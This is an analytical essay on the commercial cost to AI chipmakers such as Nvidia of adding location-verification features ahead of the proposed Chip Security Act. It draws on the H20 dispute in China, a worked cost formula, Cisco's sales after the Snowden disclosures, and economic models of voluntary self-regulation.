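Trade groups make a similar argument against the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that rushing unproven features into law "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Writing for the Information Technology Industry Council, Flynn argues in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the bill would push countries that should be core customers towards suppliers outside the United States. CSIS adds that those suppliers could present themselves as more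 neutral. Losing overseas customers would matter to the whole industry, because they provide roughly 70 per cent of American chip revenue (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025).

These are forecasts, and the trade groups' members would have to pay for the checks. They also concern a law that would bind every American chipmaker, so the relevant rivals are foreign ones such as Huawei. A company that acted alone would also have to worry about American rivals such as AMD.

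However, Nvidia held back from building such features, and the CAC accused it anyway. The regulator relied on American politicians' proposals, and in Transformer's view the tracking bill had likewise fuelled Chinese concern. If proposals in Congress are enough to prompt an accusation, a chipmaker cannot protect itself just by leaving the feature out.

### Where the H20 fits

The reply shows that abstaining gives incomplete protection, but a table of the possible outcomes makes clear that it may still help.

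| | Regulator accuses the chipmaker | Regulator does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chip has the feature | No evidence from the H20 | No evidence from the H20 |
| Chip lacks the feature | The H20, if Nvidia's denial is true | No evidence from the H20 |

To learn whether a feature makes an accusation more likely, one would have to compare chips that have it with chips that don't. Suppose ten chips have location checks and ten don't, and regulators accuse the makers of nine in the first group and three in the second. Leaving out the check would then be well worth it, even though three chips without it, which could include the H20, drew accusations anyway.

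Other cases do not fill the gaps in the table very well. Intel's Management Engine might belong in the top left cell, but Intel built it for customers' own technicians, and its accuser was an industry association. Fleet Intelligence might belong in the top right, but Nvidia has only recently started requiring anyone to use it.

The damage an accusation does also depends on the evidence behind it. The CAC had no document showing a tracker in the H20. If it had, it might have opened a formal review like the one Micron faced, which would have been harder for Nvidia to wait out than an informal summons. A chipmaker therefore needs to estimate lost sales, for which the number of accusations is only a rough guide.

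### A formula for the added cost

For a single market, the cost of adding a feature early is roughly:

**added cost = revenue at risk × (chance of losing it with the feature − chance of losing it without) + cost of building the feature**

A chipmaker estimating what such a feature costs should leave out sales it would have lost anyway. In August 2025 Nvidia hoped to sell up to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter, but it sold about $50 million. In hindsight, a disclosed tracker in the H20 could have cost it only that $50 million in the quarter, though it might also have made Beijing less willing to approve the H200 later.

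The figures below are invented to show how the formula works. They are not estimates for Nvidia or for any real country.

| Market | Annual revenue at risk | Chance of loss without the feature | Chance of loss with it | Added cost before building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly closed | $2 billion | 90% | 95% | $100 million |
| Open | $30 billion | 5% | 8% | $900 million |

The feature raises the chance of loss by five percentage points in the nearly closed market and by only three in the open one, yet the open market accounts for nine-tenths of the cost. A chipmaker that considered only Beijing's reaction would miss most of the cost, which depends on buyers in countries that are still undecided.

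Building the feature costs very little by comparison. The estimates Avellar and Grunewald cite for a location system come to less than $14 million in the first year, and the company pays for development only once, however many markets it serves. In the open market, one percentage point is worth $300 million, more than 20 times as much. Nobody can predict buyers' reactions to within a percentage point, so the formula is more useful for identifying what a company would need to know than for calculating an answer.

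The added cost can also be negative. Suppose the US government might restrict exports to the open market because of smuggling, but would exempt chips with a location check. The chance of loss without the feature could then rise from 5 to 15 per cent, while the chance with it stayed at 8 per cent. In that case, including the feature would leave the company an expected $2.1 billion better off in that market.

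The formula counts revenue, although shareholders care about profit, and it leaves out the sales a company can often make to other buyers when it loses one. It also treats markets separately, although a scandal in one could frighten buyers in another.

### Cisco after the Snowden disclosures

The best-known evidence on how distrust affects sales concerns Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents about NSA surveillance from Edward Snowden, a former agency contractor. Brookings' *NSA Revelations Have Irreparably Hurt U.S. Corporations in China* reports that Chinese official media then promoted a campaign to "de-Cisco" the country. One magazine named eight American companies as "guardian warriors" that had infiltrated the Chinese market, and called Cisco the most horrible of them.

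That November Cisco said that its orders from China had fallen 18 per cent from a year earlier. Taken alone, this looks like the price of distrust, but the company's orders had fallen in other large emerging markets too. Cisco's *Q1 2014 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2013) gives these figures:

| Country | Change in Cisco's product orders from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| China | −18% |
| India | −18% |
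| Mexico | −18% |
| Brazil | −25% |
| Russia | −30% |

India and Mexico are an imperfect guide to how Cisco would have done in China without the Snowden disclosures, because the documents also described American spying on the presidents of Brazil and Mexico, and buyers in those countries may have grown wary as well. If the comparison does hold, the disclosures cost Cisco nothing in China. John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, told analysts that the NSA affair was having an effect in China but that its effect on emerging markets as a whole was "fairly nominal", and he put more weight on slowing economies. A colleague added that the affair was making customers pause and rethink decisions but had not materially affected results so far.

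Brookings, citing Reuters, attributes Cisco's forecast of an 8 to 10 per cent fall in total revenue to the drop in China. Cisco's own explanation was much broader. Telecoms companies were hesitating between its old and new products, and it was giving up unprofitable sales of television set-top boxes. All emerging markets together made up only a little over a fifth of its product business. Revenue did fall by 7.8 per cent in the next quarter, according to eWeek's *Cisco Continues to Struggle in Emerging Markets*, but China can explain only part of that.

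Cisco had 60 products on the Chinese central government's approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014, according to a Reuters analysis in Fortune's *China drops Apple, Cisco & Intel for state purchases* (2015). Over those two years the list grew by more than 2,000 products, nearly all from Chinese makers, while the number of foreign brands fell by a third. The list did not bind local governments, state-owned enterprises or the military, and it did not show how much anyone had bought. An executive at a Western technology company told Reuters that security was a pretext for helping Chinese suppliers.

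The timing also counts against blaming Snowden for Cisco's slump in China. Fortune (2015) reported that the slump began soon after American officials warned against buying Huawei equipment in 2012, which was before Snowden leaked the documents. It was still going on in May 2015, when Cisco reported that its business in China had fallen by another 20 per cent.

Any damage in Europe seems to have been smaller or briefer. Cisco said in November 2013 that its orders from Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Russia had together fallen by 4 per cent, though central Europe was still growing. In the last quarter of its 2014 financial year, about a year after the first disclosures, its orders rose 16 per cent in Germany and 6 per cent in Britain from a year earlier, according to Converge Digest, although the spying had caused an outcry in Germany. By November 2014 the company had reported its biggest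 fiscal first quarter ever, with $12.2 billion in sales, according to *Cisco's CFO is out as sales nudge forward but profits dip* (Huddleston, 2014).

Estimates for the wider industry are weaker still. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, predicted in 2013 that American cloud companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion by 2016. Schwartz (2013), in *NSA Surveillance Fallout Costs IT Industry Billions*, notes that ITIF's backers included Cisco, Google, IBM and Intel. Fortune (2015) reported that ITIF later called the figure too low but did not replace it. Dawn's *Despite fears, NSA revelations helping US tech industry* (2013) reported that Google and Facebook were privately saying they had felt little if any effect. Muntermann's event study, *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches*, found that share prices fell abnormally on days when such revelations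 were in the news, but this measures investors' fears rather than customers' behavior.

Based on Cisco's experience, the added loss in the formula is between nothing and 18 per cent of orders in China, while growth in Germany a year later suggests that any loss there did not last. Secret surveillance should alarm buyers more than a location check described in the manual, so even Cisco's true loss would probably overstate the loss to a chipmaker that disclosed its feature.

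Juniper, an American rival of Cisco, and EMC, an American maker of storage systems, both gained business in the quarter when Cisco's Chinese orders fell. Buyers who feared all American equipment would have avoided them too, so the companies that Chinese media had singled out seem to have suffered most. This supports the case against going first, because the first chipmaker to build in a tracker would be easy to single out.

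### When suspicion begins

A governance feature usually goes through four stages: research, a tested prototype, a dormant function in chips that customers own, and an active function. The H20 dispute suggests that a chipmaker can come under suspicion at the research stage, even for research it did not do. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* and the CNAS report on governable chips both came from think tanks, but Yuyuan Tantian still used the CNAS report against Nvidia.

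A chipmaker gains little abroad by refusing to research such features. A prototype probably adds little to foreign suspicion, since a regulator that distrusts the company already assumes it can build them. Testing one in Nvidia's own laboratory also doesn't change customers' chips. Prototypes have a clearer effect in the United States, where the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites working prototypes on Nvidia chips as a reason for Congress to require location checks.

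The third stage is the hardest to defend. If a chipmaker ships 100,000 chips with a location function switched off, and an engineer in Shanghai finds it two years later, the company can truthfully say it has never used the function. But the function didn't benefit the customer, and whoever added it must have expected it to be used one day. The engineer cannot check whether the company will start using it next year.

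An active location check is easier to explain. The company can publish what the check sends, and the customer can compare that with the network traffic. The check also has an innocent purpose if it is useful to the customer, perhaps for passing an American audit.

Nobody can watch a kill switch work without losing the use of a chip, so an active one looks the same as a dormant one until somebody uses it. A dormant function is more worrying if the manufacturer or a government can turn it on than if only the owner can, as with remote-management tools that a company's own technicians enable.

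Some features do not have to be built into a chip in advance and left dormant. According to a rebuilding.tech proposal for export rules that depend on a chip's features, location checks based on response times can use functions already present on advanced chips. A company could test such a check, hold it back, and release it as software when a law or a customer required it. The proposal also lists mechanisms that may need years of research before anyone can build them securely, including licences that enforce location limits even when the chip is offline.

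If a secure version of those licences needs new circuits, a chipmaker that expected a mandate would have to build them into chips designed years before the mandate and leave them unused. Chipmakers are therefore most tempted to ship dormant circuits for the functions that Chinese buyers fear most.

A suspicious regulator may not accept any of these distinctions, because any chip with updatable firmware could in principle gain new functions later. A chipmaker can leave out tracking features, but it cannot easily sell a modern AI chip to which nobody could ever add them.

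### What a company might gain by moving early

The most valuable reward would be easier export licences. The Chip Security Act includes a statement that secure chips could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to allies, according to Legis1, a site that follows legislation. The statement is a "sense of Congress" provision, which does not oblige the Commerce Department to do anything, so a chipmaker would be unwise to count on it. The rule that rebuilding.tech proposes would be worth much more, because a chip with the right features would automatically qualify for better terms.

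Customers might also value being able to prove that their chips haven't been diverted. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that accurate location reports could provide this evidence and so reduce the burden of complying with export controls. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, see broader commercial demand for verification from AI developers, data centres and their customers. But much of the demand they describe is for proof that data stays confidential or that a provider is running the model it promised, and a location check can't prove either.

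A chipmaker that builds these features early may also influence the rule. The bill requires only feasible techniques, and a working system on 100,000 chips is likely to affect what officials consider feasible. In a letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers to evaluate the proposals with industry and NIST before legislating. In such an evaluation, a company with real data would have an advantage over companies that could offer only objections. If its design became the standard, its rivals would have to catch up.

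Lobbying can achieve some of the same things, and it leaves no function in a chip for a foreign regulator to find. In 2025 Nvidia helped get a related measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the annual defence bill, but a year later it faced three chip measures in the next one. Faisal reported that at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill, and that Huang did not recall the remark Banks attributed to him. A modest location system might cost about $5 million.

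### Voluntary action under the threat of a law

Economists have studied whether companies can head off a strict law by restraining themselves first. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model it as a game between polluting firms and the consumers who want less pollution. It has three stages:

1. The firms choose how much pollution control to adopt voluntarily. They cannot go back on this choice.
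2. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to pay the cost of organising themselves. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government may require more control.
3. The firms compete to sell their products.

Total pollution control is Z = Zᵥ + Zₘ, where Zᵥ is the voluntary part and Zₘ is the part the government adds. Voluntary control can prevent lobbying because consumers gain more from it when they don't lobby than when they do.

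Voluntary action is profitable for firms when the cost to consumers of organising is moderate, and coordination between firms widens that range. If the cost is very high, consumers will never lobby, so firms have no reason to act. If it is very low, firms would have to concede so much to prevent lobbying that they may not bother.

If consumers lobby anyway, then under the paper's main assumptions, voluntary control reduces what the government adds, but by less than the amount firms volunteer. In a made-up example, if firms volunteer 10 units of control, the government might add 24 units instead of 30. The firms would end up with 34 units, more than if they had waited.

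The paper's evidence comes from 17 toxic chemicals that American law did not restrict. Factory releases of these chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, and the economists used that membership to measure the threat of regulation. The findings fit the theory, but they are clearer evidence that threats of regulation prompt voluntary action than that voluntary action prevents laws.

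In the chip dispute, the members of Congress who want location checks correspond to the consumers in the model. By late 2026 they could organise with very little effort. The bill had 30 House backers from both parties, according to Legis1. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates thought the chip measures more likely to pass after news of Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Huang disputes that the person worked for China. Better location software could not have prevented that news. If the model is a fair guide, Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds came too late to head off the bill, and a similar step in 2024 would have had a better chance.

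The model fits chipmakers imperfectly. It assumes that firms cannot undo their voluntary action, but Nvidia could drop its requirement next year, so lawmakers have less reason to be satisfied with a voluntary measure. The model also assumes that consumers like what the firms are doing. Nvidia's foreign customers may not, which would make voluntary action more expensive for a chipmaker than for a chemical company whose buyers prefer clean air.

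Companies that could comply cheaply have another reason to hesitate. Maxwell explains in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that a firm that goes well beyond what the law requires reveals that its costs are low, and may face stricter enforcement if a law passes. A firm that acts like the rest of its industry has a better claim to flexible treatment.

The June 2026 text allows a waiver for "undue burden", but a company that already requires its foreign neoclouds to run location software would struggle to argue that location checks are such a burden. Nvidia may already be in this position. AMD might still be able to make that argument.

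### Ways to lower the cost

Disclosure is the cheapest precaution. Much of the anger at American companies in 2013 was about secret access, and a chipmaker that describes its feature in the manual cannot be caught hiding it. But disclosure does not create consent, and it gives an unfriendly regulator something to quote. It should help most with open-market buyers, who are deciding whether to trust the company, and will help least with officials who want to promote domestic chips anyway.

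Buyers have less to lose if a location check cannot disable the chip, because someone who misused the check could not shut down the data centre. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that checks based on response times "could not affect chip operation". That is true of the check itself, but buyers will want to know what later updates could do. Nvidia could make a promise not to disable chips more believable by keeping the location software separate from the firmware that controls the chip, as it has largely done with Fleet Intelligence.

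Outside inspection would help buyers check such promises. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes mechanisms that would be fully open source and auditable, so that rival governments could all trust them, and that would resist tampering even by a state. These are research proposals for future chips, so a company that wanted to reassure customers in 2026 would have to open its existing products to inspection. American technology companies have resisted such demands before. Fortune's article on state purchases reported that they complained to Beijing in early 2015 about rules that forced suppliers of Chinese banks to hand over secret source code. Some buyers might accept a compromise in which a laboratory in a third country could read the code but not keep it, though others would ask who had chosen the laboratory.

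Nvidia could also sell a Chinese version of a chip without the location check, since a chip licensed for sale in China has little need for one. Giving that version a separate signing key would prevent it from running firmware written for other markets. Chinese buyers would still have to believe that Nvidia had done this, and Nvidia would hold both keys.

The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other measures headed for the defence bill, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Faisal reported. During the ban, Nvidia could add any governance feature to those chips without risking legal sales in China, so the cost would depend almost entirely on how buyers elsewhere responded.

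A mandate that covers every American chipmaker would remove the disadvantage of going first. A cloud provider in the Gulf could no longer avoid a location check by choosing AMD over Nvidia, but it could still choose Huawei, which American law does not bind. How much that matters depends on Huawei's output, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts at 200,000 AI chips a year, against an estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for the H20 alone. On those figures Huawei would have few chips to spare for the Gulf, but American chipmakers will be less protected if its production catches up.

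If Congress required tracking functions, American chipmakers could no longer tell Chinese buyers that the government had nothing to do with them, as they could if they added the functions voluntarily. The law would apply equally to Nvidia and AMD, but it might make buyers suspicious of both.

The companies could instead agree on a common standard before Congress imposes one. Maxwell and colleagues argue that competition law should allow such coordination, because firms that act together can prevent regulation more often. A joint standard would keep any one company from being the only one with a tracker, and its members could leave out shutdown functions. It would work best if they published it before the government asked them to, but it is too late for that with AI chips.
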